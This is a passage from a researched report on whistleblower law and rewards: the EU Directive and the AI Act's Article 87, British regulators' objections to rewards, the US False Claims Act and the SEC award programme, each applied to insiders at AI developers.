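The Directive also protects disclosures to the media or the public, but only in certain situations. An insider may go public if an authority has received her report and has not taken appropriate action in time. She may go public at once if she reasonably believes the public interest is in imminent danger, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She may also do so if she has good reason to expect that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation, or to believe that the authority is colluding with the company.

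Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three days, and its staff find that the model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen. An authority with three months to respond could not help in time. An employee who told a newspaper would have a good argument that the danger was imminent, provided she was reporting a breach of EU law. If the release were a year away, she would have to report to the authority first.

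The Directive addresses the earlier worry about trade secrets by treating the disclosure of a secret as lawful if the insider meets its conditions and had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure necessary to reveal the breach. That would not cover publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, to prove that the company had skipped a safety test. Competitors might still learn something useful from a justified disclosure, and the EU accepts that risk. Koivula and Koch add that member states have often made going public a last resort.

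### National laws fall short

Employees enforce their rights through national law, so the Directive's value depends on 27 legislatures. The deadline for passing laws was December 2021, but not all of them had done so until July 2025. According to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026), none yet complies fully. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reviewed the laws in 2024 and found gaps in the subjects they covered, the conditions for protection and the measures against retaliation. It had too little information to assess how the laws worked in practice.

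The Commission has taken states to court for missing the deadline, and the court has imposed large fines. By April 2026 the Commission had not taken states to court over defects in the laws they passed. It did open a case when Slovakia tried to abolish its whistleblowing authority, and the Slovak government backed down.

There is still little evidence on results. Transparency International's *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers* faults countries for not collecting and publishing data on cases and their outcomes. Nobody can calculate win rates for most of Europe, whereas American legislators can at least see OSHA's, poor though they may look. The EESC, an EU advisory body, studied Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania and concluded that the Directive had improved the laws and raised awareness, but that many practical obstacles still discouraged people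 from reporting.

The Commission is now evaluating the Directive and collected views from the public between January and April 2026. Nowers and Terracol (2026), in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, warn that a revision could weaken the law as well as strengthen it.

### Article 87 and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 has applied the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. An employee of a frontier developer can now report, for example, that one of its most capable models lacks the cybersecurity protection that Article 55 requires.

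Lawmakers amended the AI Act just before that date. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 87 and its starting date stayed the same. What changed was the timetable for some of the duties whose breach an insider might report:

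| Rules | Date from which they apply |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Protection for people who report infringements (Article 87) | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI that produces intimate images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in uses such as hiring, education and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

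The Council of the European Union (2026) explains that the high-risk rules were delayed because the necessary standards and national authorities were not ready. Because of the delay, someone who discovers in 2026 that a hiring tool lacks the human oversight that those rules will require does not yet have a breach of that duty to report, although she may be able to point to a breach of data protection law.

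Before August 2026, insiders were protected only if their concerns fell within one of the Directive's existing fields. An employee could report that a chatbot mishandled personal data or that an AI-controlled product was unsafe, but she could not be sure of protection if her only complaint was that a developer had ignored the AI Act's rules on models. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), a commentary by a group that supports AI insiders, argued that the whole Act already counted as product safety law. That argument is reasonable, but few employees would want to be the first to rely on it.

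Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether Article 87 protects reports about risks that arise solely from a company's internal use of a model. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its definition of putting an AI system into service includes a company's own use within the EU, but its rules on general-purpose models apply to models placed on the market. A developer might run an unreleased model inside its American offices for months and give it access to the company's code and computers. An engineer worried about that could have no infringement to report. Under the British Act, she would only need to report a likely danger to someone's health or safety, whether or not the company had released the model.

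### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and in November 2025 it launched a channel for insiders. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously, in any EU language, and attach documents. They can then use a secure inbox to follow progress and answer questions without giving their names.

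The Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI, which gave limited advice on the channel's policies, reports that three dedicated staff members receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI also cautions that the Office has yet to prove it can enforce the rules.

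People outside the EU can use the tool, which matters because most frontier developers are headquartered in the United States. An employee in San Francisco can send evidence to Brussels but gets no European protection against retaliation. She depends on anonymity, which may not help much if only five people knew what she reported. AIWI suggests that she might gain protection in the United States if she separately tells the SEC that the company misled investors.

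Employees in Europe face a different difficulty. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, but reporting to it may offer slightly less certain protection until national law is clear. Although the Directive itself treats a report to an EU body the same as one to a national authority, Koivula and Koch expect the strongest protection to come from reporting to national authorities, since national laws may take time to catch up with the AI Act. In the sum set out earlier, the AI Office's tool raises p and lowers q but adds no B, because the office pays no rewards.

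### Why British regulators rejected rewards

After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission on banking asked Britain's regulators to look into American-style rewards. The regulators were the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, which supervises their financial soundness. In 2013 both visited the SEC and other American agencies, and the FCA sent a member of staff to work at the SEC. In a 2014 note, they recommended against rewards.

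They argued first that rewards would help very few people, because less than 1 percent of the whistleblowing cases they received led to a financial penalty. If a report has a 1 percent chance of leading to a £20 million penalty, a reward of 10 percent of the penalty is worth only £20,000 on average to a person deciding whether to report.

That average is misleading because it includes vague suspicions and minor complaints. A trader who holds the emails that prove a fraud has a much better chance of producing a penalty, and a reward is meant to draw out that trader. The figure does show that money cannot replace protection for the other reporters, since most of their information led the regulators to supervise a firm more closely without fining it.

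The FCA and PRA also found no empirical evidence that rewards had increased the number or quality of reports in the United States. The SEC's programme was then about three years old and had paid only a handful of awards, so the lack of evidence was only a weak sign that rewards had failed. The section on what studies show covers later research on this question and on the regulators' fear of malicious or speculative tips.

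The FCA and PRA also objected that employees hoping for a large payment might bypass their company's own reporting channels, and that some might entrap colleagues in a crime in order to report it. A defence lawyer could also attack the credibility of a witness who stood to gain from a conviction. Finally, many senior bankers already had a duty to be open with their regulators, and the FCA and PRA disliked the idea of paying millions to well-paid people for doing their duty. This last objection is a reason to exclude people who have such a duty, but not junior employees who don't.

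Instead, the regulators proposed to make a senior manager at each firm accountable for its whistleblowing procedures. The regulators would also publish annual reports on how they handled disclosures themselves. They noted that whistleblowers had asked for better protection for everyone rather than large payments to a few. But a legislature can provide both protection and payments, as the US Congress did in the Dodd-Frank Act.

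The note's figures offer some support for doing without rewards. The number of cases the FCA recorded rose by 55 percent in 2012 and 42 percent in 2013, and the regulators expected a further rise of around 30 percent in 2014, to about 1,200. That implies roughly 420 cases in 2011, so the number was expected to nearly triple in three years without any payments. The figures can't show how many more people would have come forward for money, or how good the reports were.

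### Rewards for tax and cartel informants

British agencies were already paying for some information in 2014. The FCA and PRA dismissed those schemes as a precedent because they mainly paid covert informants, who the regulators said were "very different" from whistleblowers. That distinction is hard to maintain when an employee informs on her own company. The government has since expanded both main schemes.

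The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) pays for information about cartels, in which businesses secretly fix prices or divide up markets. In June 2023 it raised the maximum reward from £100,000 to £250,000, according to Willkie's *CMA increases rewards for illegal cartel informants* (2023). The CMA's *Cartels being first to apply for leniency matters more than ever* (2025) still advertised that amount. The maximum is the same however large the cartel, so a senior employee may stand to lose more than she could gain by reporting it.

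The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), went further in November 2025. Its Strengthened Reward Scheme offers informants 15 to 30 percent of the tax HMRC collects because of their report, excluding penalties and interest, if that tax is at least £1.5 million. The smallest qualifying case could bring an informant between £225,000 and £450,000. In the 2023/24 tax year, HMRC paid all its informants a combined £978,256, according to the National Law Review. Clifford Chance's *A sign of things to come* (2025) describes the scheme as modelled on the American tax authority's programme.

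The terms are less generous than the percentages suggest. Under HMRC's *Reporting serious tax avoidance or evasion*, every reward is discretionary, so an informant whose tip succeeds may still receive nothing. HMRC accepts anonymous reports but will not pay for them. It also refuses to pay people who are already legally required to disclose the information, which addresses the objection to rewarding people for doing their duty. Payment may take years, and HMRC gives no feedback on reports in the meantime.

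Pressure for wider rewards has also come from within government. Nick Ephgrave called for an American-style programme while he was director of the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud and bribery. He said that his agency might be missing a significant number of leads because of the lack of incentives.

Britain's experience with cartel rewards could help settle the argument, but the government keeps the figures secret. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business and Trade*, it confirmed that the CMA had paid rewards but declined to say how many or their total value. The CMA handles so few cases that even totals could, over time, reveal which ones involved an informant.

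## The False Claims Act: suing on the government's behalf for a share

Under the US False Claims Act, an insider whose case succeeds has a legal right to a share of the money recovered, whereas a British tax informant is paid at the tax agency's discretion. The American insider can also take the case to court herself if the government declines to. But the Act can only be used against people who cheat the government.

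### From 1863 to 1986

Congress passed the Act in 1863, during the Civil War, because contractors were cheating the Union army. A private person who sued on the government's behalf, called a relator, could keep half of what the defendant paid.

Those terms made it profitable to sue over frauds the government had already found, and by the early 1940s some relators were copying their complaints from criminal indictments. In 1943 Congress barred suits that relied on information the government already had. It also cut the relator's share to at most 10 percent if the government took over the case and 25 percent if it did not. The bar shut out genuine informants too. When Wisconsin found a fraud on Medicaid, the public health programme for poorer people, it told federal officials and then sued. An appeals court threw out the suit in 1984 because the government already knew about the fraud, even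 though Wisconsin was the one that had reported it.

Senator Grassley, who later co-wrote section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley, led a revival of the Act in 1986. Congress guaranteed relators a minimum share, banned retaliation and replaced the 1943 bar with a narrower one on suits based on facts that were already public. Before 1986, most defendants owed double the government's loss plus a $2,000 penalty, according to notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*. Since then, they have owed triple the loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The 1986 law set that penalty at $5,000 to $10,000, and inflation adjustments had raised it to between $13,946 and $27,894 by 2024.

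### A qui tam case from complaint to payment

The relator doesn't have to be an employee. She files her complaint in a federal court under seal, so neither the defendant nor the public learns of it, and gives the Justice Department a copy along with nearly all the important evidence she has. Once she files, nobody else except the government can sue over the same facts, so she has good reason to hurry. If three engineers separately discover the same false test report, only the first to file can collect a share.

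The department investigates while the case is under seal. The law allows 60 days for this, but judges can grant extensions and often do. In May 2026 the department promised to speed up cases about fraud on state-run benefit programmes, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Its lawyers should finish their first review of these cases within 60 days if they can, and within 120 at most. The promise does not cover cases against defence or software contractors.

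The department then decides whether to join the case. If it joins, it takes charge and can settle over the relator's objection if a judge finds the settlement fair. If it declines, she can continue alone, but she has to prove the fraud without the government's investigators and lawyers.

A relator who continues alone needs written consent from the court and the Attorney General to drop the case, which makes it hard for a company to buy her silence with a private settlement. The Justice Department can intervene later and have the case dismissed, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Polansky* (2023). The department has been encouraging prosecutors to seek more dismissals, according to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026). More dismissals would reduce how much the qui tam route raises p, the chance that someone acts on the insider's report.

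In a successful case, the relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds if the government joined, depending on how much she contributed, and 25 to 30 percent if it did not. A court can reduce the share of someone who planned the fraud, and a person convicted of taking part gets nothing. A relator who continues alone with a clearly frivolous case may have to pay the defendant's legal fees, which partly addresses the British regulators' worry about malicious reports.

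### From a false invoice to the relator's share

Suppose a supplier sends the Defense Department 20 invoices totaling $4 million, each stating that its electrical relays have passed military testing. The supplier skipped the tests, and the relays are worth only $1 million, so the government has lost $3 million. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes a similar real case in which the Justice Department accused a supplier of charging for "military grade" relays that the supplier knew had not met the testing requirements.

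If the case goes to judgment, the supplier owes triple the loss, or $9 million, plus 20 penalties of $14,000 each, or $280,000. A settlement would normally cost it less. The table assumes a settlement at double the loss with no penalties because, according to Gibson Dunn, the department has traditionally not sought penalties when it settles. It also assumes that the relator's share falls in the middle of the permitted range and that her lawyers take 40 percent of it.

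| | Government joins and settles | Government joins and wins | Relator wins alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier pays | $6,000,000 | $9,280,000 | $9,280,000 |
| Relator's share | $1,200,000 (20%) | $1,856,000 (20%) | $2,552,000 (27.5%) |
| Her lawyers take | $480,000 | $742,400 | $1,020,800 |
| She keeps, before tax | $720,000 | $1,113,600 | $1,531,200 |

The supplier must also pay her reasonable legal fees, so she may be able to negotiate a lower percentage with her lawyers.

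A whistleblower receives the most if she wins alone, but the larger share may not make up for the greater risk. If she has a 60 percent chance of a settlement with the government's help and a 20 percent chance of winning alone, her expected payment is $432,000 with the government and about $306,000 without it.

Penalties can exceed damages when a company submits many small invoices. If the supplier had billed the same $4 million in 2,000 invoices, the penalties would be $28 million. In a March 2026 judgment against a salesman in a pharmacy kickback case, penalties made up $14.7 million of a total of about $31 million.

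### The separate right to sue over retaliation

Section 3730(h) of the Act lets an employee, contractor or agent sue an employer that punishes her for trying to stop a violation. She can sue in federal court without first complaining to an agency such as OSHA. She does not need to have filed a qui tam suit, because the section also protects "other efforts to stop" fraud on the government.

The remedy under section 3730(h) includes double back pay. The analyst in the Sarbanes-Oxley example, who lost $500,000 in pay over six years, would receive $1 million plus the same $80,000 in interest. Given her borrowing costs, that award would be worth about $610,000 to her on the day she lost her job, compared with losses of $389,000. The remedy would therefore cover her expected loss if she had about a 64 percent chance of winning.

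But she may be less likely to win than under Sarbanes-Oxley. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (2026), a Fifth Circuit case, Judge Willett wrote that a worker must allege that she did something the Act protects, that her employer knew, and that her employer punished her because of it. The contributing-factor standard does not apply, and many courts require proof that the employer would not have punished her otherwise. An analyst whose report was one of several reasons for her dismissal could therefore win under Sarbanes-Oxley but lose under the False Claims Act.

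### Recoveries and the number of suits

Settlements and judgments under the Act exceeded $6.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the highest annual total, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Health care accounted for over $5.7 billion of that total. More than $5.3 billion came from qui tam suits, and relators filed 1,297 new ones, up from 980 the year before. Settlements and judgments since 1986 total more than $85 billion.

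The government has not yet collected all of the record sum. *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, by TAF, a group that supports whistleblowers, notes that the sum includes a $1.6 billion verdict against Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen, which has appealed. Without that verdict the total would be about $5.2 billion, still well above the $2.9 billion of fiscal 2024.

The number of qui tam suits is a poor guide to how many insiders come forward. The Justice Department says that "data miners", people and firms that search public data for signs of fraud, have filed more than 45 percent of these suits since the start of fiscal 2024. Relators filed about another 780 suits in the first half of fiscal 2026, according to Gibson Dunn. Over those two and a half years, everyone other than data miners filed fewer than 700 suits a year on average.

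### What the relator has to prove

A qui tam suit requires a false claim for public money, such as an invoice, or a false statement that avoids a payment owed to the government, such as a customs duty. The company must have acted knowingly, which includes reckless disregard for the truth but not an honest mistake.

The falsehood must also be material. *31 U.S.C. §§ 3729-3733* defines this broadly, as anything "capable of influencing" payment, but the Supreme Court has applied the definition strictly. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the parents of a teenage girl who died after a bad reaction to medicine from a mental-health clinic sued the clinic's owner. The clinic had billed Medicaid for treatment by staff who lacked the required licences and supervision.

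The Court unanimously agreed that a bill can be fraudulent if it describes a service and leaves out a breach of an important requirement. But it called the test for importance, or materiality, "demanding". A requirement is not material just because the contract makes it a condition of payment, or because the government could have refused to pay. If officials knew about the breach and paid in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. In the relay example, the engineer's case would be much weaker if the Army had learned about the skipped tests and kept buying.

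A court must normally dismiss a suit if substantially the same allegations have already appeared in the news, a federal report or certain federal proceedings. In October 2026 a judge said this rule might defeat a suit accusing the defence contractor Fluor of labour trafficking, because "a bunch of stuff" about the company had already come out (Law360's *Judge Probes Public Disclosure Bar in Fluor FCA Lawsuit*).

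The rule has an exception for an "original source". An insider qualifies if she gave her information to the government before it became public, or if she has independent knowledge that adds materially to the public account and gives it to the government before suing. An employee who may want to bring a qui tam suit is therefore safer telling the government before she talks to a newspaper.

### Zafirov and the constitutional challenge

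Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer and related companies in 2019 for allegedly defrauding Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. The defendants argued that the Constitution does not allow private people to bring such cases. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Mizelle, in Florida, agreed and dismissed the suit.

She relied on the Appointments Clause, which requires the president, a court or a department head to appoint federal officers. According to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026), she applied a Supreme Court test that defines an officer as someone who holds a continuing position created by law and exercises significant authority. She concluded that relators meet both conditions because they prosecute wrongdoers in the name of the United States, but that nobody has appointed them.

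Zafirov answered that relators pursue a private interest, do not wield significant authority and hold no continuing position. In *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* (2026), decided on September 1, the Eleventh Circuit accepted the last point and reversed the lower court's ruling. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026), the court reasoned that a relator's role ends with the case, brings at most one payment, and belongs to her personally, so nobody can succeed her in it.

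The court did not decide whether relators exercise significant authority. It also sent two other arguments back to Judge Mizelle, one based on the Vesting Clause, which gives executive power to the president, and one based on the Take Care Clause, which makes the president responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. Challengers say a president cannot do this if private people whom the president cannot remove enforce the law in the country's name. Judge Mizelle has already described what relators do as "core executive power", so she may well find this persuasive.

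Defenders of the Act have two main replies. The first is that Congress has passed qui tam laws since 1789. *Ruling Reaffirms the False Claims Act does not violate the Appointments Clause*, by Phillips & Cohen, a firm that represents whistleblowers, relies on this history. The second is that the government keeps considerable control, since it can take over a case, settle it or ask a court to end it. This reply is stronger if the department can dismiss suits freely, but that power reduces relators' independence, which is much of what makes the Act useful to them.

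No federal appeals court has accepted the constitutional challenge to the qui tam provisions. Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) lists the Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits as having rejected it earlier, but two Fifth Circuit judges have recently criticised their court's position. Supreme Court Justice Thomas has written that there are "substantial arguments" against the provisions, and Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett want to consider the issue in a suitable case. It takes four justices to accept a case. The Janssen appeal, which the Third Circuit heard in March 2026, raises the same issue, but the court has sent the parties to mediation, and a settlement would leave the issue undecided.

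Qui tam suits remain lawful for now. If the challengers win, the Justice Department could still bring its own cases, and whistleblowers could probably still sue over retaliation. If Congress gave AI insiders a similar right to sue on the government's behalf, courts might strike it down. Bounties would avoid that risk because an agency brings the case. State legislatures have more freedom because the constitutional clauses at issue limit only the federal government.

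### False statements by AI suppliers

*Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (Fina and Suzor, 2025) reports that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million in fiscal 2022 to $4.6 billion a year later. By March 2026 federal spending on AI was approaching $10 billion, according to *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026), a memo from O'Melveny, a law firm that defends companies in False Claims Act cases.

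The law firm O'Melveny warns that a developer could be sued over what it told an agency about a system's capabilities, accuracy or limitations, whether in winning the contract or in later certifications. A developer that sells only to contractors is also at risk. If it tells a defence firm that its model meets the government's security requirements when it knows the model does not, and the firm repeats the statement when it bills the Pentagon, the developer may have "caused" a false claim.

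In November 2026, Federal News Network asked in *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* whether a defense AI company had overstated its ability to predict world events. A company that knowingly did this to win a contract could be liable under the Act for the invoices it then submitted.

Cybersecurity cases show how suits over an AI company's security promises might work. In fiscal 2025 the Justice Department reached nine cybersecurity settlements worth $52 million, according to Data Protection Report's *The DOJ's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative Lives On* (2026). In a later case that began with a whistleblower, two related companies agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that they had not met security requirements in contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA (Smoak, 2026, *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M*). Liability depends on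 whether the company misled the government, so a developer that suffers a break-in after describing its weaknesses honestly faces much less legal risk than one that hid them.

According to Gibson Dunn, two asphalt companies agreed to pay $30 million in February 2026 after the Justice Department accused them of skipping required tests for more than a decade and submitting results copied from earlier reports. An AI developer would be doing much the same thing if it skipped a safety test its contract required and sent the agency an older model's results.

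The Act sets damages at three times the government's financial loss, so they may be small even when the danger is great. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. If a developer lied about the security of a model it supplied at that price, it would owe mostly penalties, and a single invoice would lead to only one penalty. The relator's share of that penalty would be less than her lawyer's fee for a day's work.

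Agencies can widen the Act's reach by changing their contracts. If an agency required a developer, as a condition of payment, to test each new model for dangerous capabilities and report the results truthfully, a lie about those tests could support a qui tam suit without a new statute. The Trump administration has used contract terms this way against corporate diversity programmes. A March 2026 executive order told agencies to have contractors certify that they do not engage in what it calls racially discriminatory practices. In April, IBM agreed to pay about $17 million in a case over existing contract terms, though it denied liability. A safety clause would still have to pass the *Escobar* test, so an agency would need to show that it would withhold payment over a missing or false result.

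### Why most safety warnings fall outside

Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that misdescribed its safety tests. If the company sold its model only to the public, an employee would have no qui tam case, because the company never asked the government for money. If it gave the same false results to the Defense Department to win a contract, she might have a strong case, even though the danger to the public would be the same.

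A warning about safety may not count as a warning about fraud, even when the government is the customer. Brook Jackson oversaw test sites for Ventavia, which ran part of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules and recommended a pause in enrolment. About two weeks into the job, she reported her concerns to the federal drug regulator, and Ventavia dismissed her the same day.

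Jackson filed a qui tam suit, alleging that the government had authorised and bought the vaccine based on false data. The Justice Department declined to join and later asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that her claims lacked merit and conflicted with public-health policy, and that the litigation would burden federal agencies. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal.

Her retaliation claim failed too. The trial judge found that she had not adequately alleged that she did anything the Act protects, or that Ventavia knew of it, and the Fifth Circuit agreed that the claim should be dismissed. An AI safety researcher could easily make the same mistake by writing to her manager only that a model needs more testing before release, because the company can then say that she never mentioned fraud. She would be better protected if she wrote that the company was billing an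 agency for tests it had not done, if that was true.

The procedure is also a poor way to warn of urgent danger. The company may keep using or selling the product while the complaint is under seal. Government lawyers can alert another agency during that time, but the Act gives no one the power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

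## The SEC whistleblower programme: cash awards from a regulator

Under the False Claims Act, insiders who expose fraud on the government can receive a share of the money recovered. Section 922 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act offers a similar share to insiders who expose fraud on investors, but the SEC controls the case. It decides whether to investigate, whom to charge and, within limits, how much to pay the whistleblower.

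### How the programme works

A whistleblower doesn't have to work for the company or live in the United States. In fiscal 2025 the most foreign tips came from Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A banker in London, where regulators refuse to pay for information, may therefore earn an American award if the conduct also broke US securities law. The programme's rules, as published by the SEC (2014), cover violations that have happened, are happening or are "about to occur". Only individuals qualify, so a firm that tests a company's products cannot claim an award, although its researchers can.

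A whistleblower who reports anonymously through a lawyer must still give the SEC her name before it pays. The information has to come from her own knowledge or analysis, and the SEC must not already have it from someone else. She also has to volunteer it, so she must send it before the SEC asks her about the subject.

If the SEC's case ends in orders to pay more than $1 million, the agency posts a notice on its website. Anyone who thinks her tip contributed then has 90 days to claim an award. SEC staff make a preliminary decision, which she can contest, and the commissioners make the final one. Under the U.S. Code, she can appeal a refusal to a federal court within 30 days, but she can't appeal the size of an award that falls between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected.

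Within that range, the SEC usually gives the most weight to how significant the information is. It also pays more for help during the investigation, for tips about frauds that are still harming investors, and to people who used their company's internal reporting system. It pays less to people who waited too long to report, took part in the misconduct or interfered with the internal system. In fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards for delay, four because the whistleblower had joined in or profited from the misconduct, and none for interference.

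Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30 percent of the money collected if that share comes to no more than $5 million, unless she behaved badly or gave little help. Just above that limit, a larger recovery can lead to a smaller award. A case that brings in $16 million would normally earn her $4.8 million, while one that brings in $20 million would earn her only $4 million if the SEC set her share at 20 percent.

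The SEC pays awards from the Investor Protection Fund, which it fills with sanctions that it does not return to victims. The fund held $318.5 million at the end of fiscal 2025, after paying out $170.2 million during the year, much of it for awards granted earlier. If the fund can't cover an award, the SEC makes up the difference from the money it collected in that case. The agency is not allowed to consider the fund's balance when it sets an award, so large payments to earlier whistleblowers don't reduce what later ones receive.

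### Five years from tip to payment

Suppose a sales manager at a publicly traded software company discovers that it has been recording fictitious sales.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2021 | Her lawyer sends the SEC a tip without naming her |
| June 2021 | The SEC opens an investigation. Over the next two years she explains the company's records to its staff through her lawyer |
| September 15, 2023 | The company agrees to pay $40 million: $25 million in illegal gains and interest, and a $15 million penalty |
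| October 31, 2023 | The SEC posts its notice |
| January 29, 2024 | The 90 days run out. She has filed her claim in time |
| March 2026 | SEC staff recommend an award of 20 percent |
| June 2026 | The commissioners approve it |
| August 2026 | The company has paid $30 million so far, and she receives $6 million |

She will get another $2 million if the company pays the remaining $10 million. If it goes bankrupt first, she may get nothing more. In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted an award to a whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions and saved its staff a lot of time, but it paid nothing because it had collected no money from the wrongdoers.

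Her lawyer takes $2.4 million of the first payment, at the 40 percent fee assumed in the False Claims Act example. Under the SEC programme, the company does not have to contribute to her legal fees. She keeps $3.6 million before tax. If she could borrow only at 10 percent a year, that $3.6 million was worth about $2.1 million to her on the day her lawyer filed the tip.

### How few tips lead to an award

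The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. It made awards to 48 people that year, or about one for every 300 of the remaining 15,000 tips. The comparison is rough because awards are usually for tips sent several years earlier, but the ratio for fiscal 2024 was also low, at about one in 230.

Whistleblowers have a better chance of an award once their claims reach a final decision. Roughly one in seven people who reached that stage in fiscal 2025 got an award, while the SEC refused 275. Those refused included people whose information never reached the investigators or played no part in the case.

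Annual award totals have varied widely. *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (Sadoudi, 2026) gives the total for 2023, and *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports the latest figures.

| Fiscal year | People awarded | Total awarded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | about $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
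| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

A few very large awards account for much of the money. One person received nearly $279 million in 2023, almost half of that year's total. Two people shared about $98 million in fiscal 2024, then the fifth-largest award in the programme's history, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). In June 2026 a whistleblower received nearly $20 million for exposing an alleged scheme to manipulate securities (WFTV's *Whistleblower’s tip leads to $20M SEC award in Florida case* (2026)).

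By the end of fiscal 2026, the SEC had awarded more than $2.4 billion. The section on what studies show covers whether the programme deters fraud.

### Complaints about how the SEC runs the programme

Whistleblowers complain most about delay. NYU's *Bipartisan Bill Offers Needed Reforms to SEC Whistleblower Program* (2025) says the agency has become faster, but objects that decisions on awards "can still drag on for years". An earlier reform bill would have required the SEC to decide within a year of the deadline for claims, according to Thomson Reuters' *Bipartisan Support for Whistleblower Protections*. Under that rule, the sales manager in the example above would have had her answer by January 2025 instead of June 2026.

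The SEC has responded mainly by disposing of weak claims more quickly. In fiscal 2025 it issued 198 preliminary decisions under a shortened procedure. It also barred five people from the programme, using its power to exclude anyone who files three or more frivolous claims.

That power doesn't obviously solve the problem of mass filings, because it applies to claims for awards and not to tips. If someone sends thousands of tips but never claims an award, the SEC has no frivolous claims to count against them. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out* attributes about 7,000 tips in fiscal 2023 and 14,000 in fiscal 2024 to the same two people. Their 2024 tips made up more than half of all those the SEC received that year.

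Another complaint is that a small group of lawyers does unusually well. The legal scholar Alexander Platt argued in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023) that the SEC leaves much of the sifting of tips to whistleblowers' lawyers, and that well-connected specialists benefit. Some of them used to work for the agency, including Sean McKessy, the first head of its whistleblower office, who is now a partner at a firm that represents whistleblowers (Phillips and Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026)). Lawyers who know what investigators need can save the government time by turning away hopeless cases. But since they are paid from the award, they also have reason to turn away insiders with good evidence whose cases would bring in little money.

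Outsiders can't easily judge whether these lawyers' clients get special treatment, because the SEC removes identifying details from its award decisions. In its 2025 report, the SEC disclosed that a group of whistleblowers shared about $12 million and that some of them suffered hardships for reporting, but it did not name the company. The SEC has to protect whistleblowers' identities, but it could still publish more statistics, such as how long claims take and how awards are spread among law firms.

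The programme also depends on who runs the agency. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair under President Trump, has argued that it creates "perverse incentives", according to Jacobin's *Trump’s SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* (2026). In the first three months of fiscal 2026, the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided (Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). A government shutdown that closed the agency for nearly half of that period may partly explain the lack of awards.

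By August 10 the SEC had awarded $88 million to 25 people (Wang 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*). About 40 more awards, worth some $70 million, followed in the last seven weeks of the fiscal year. The awards later in the year don't support a February claim by Jacobin, a left-wing magazine, that the administration had "effectively silenced" the programme. Smoak, whose law firm represents whistleblowers, thinks the SEC has become stingier with awards but still strongly supports the programme.

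Smaller penalties could limit future awards more than a sceptical chair does. The SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026 (SEC, 2026). Even if whistleblowers' tips had led to every case and the SEC collected every dollar, awards at the 30 percent maximum would total about $329 million, little more than half of what the agency awarded in 2023.

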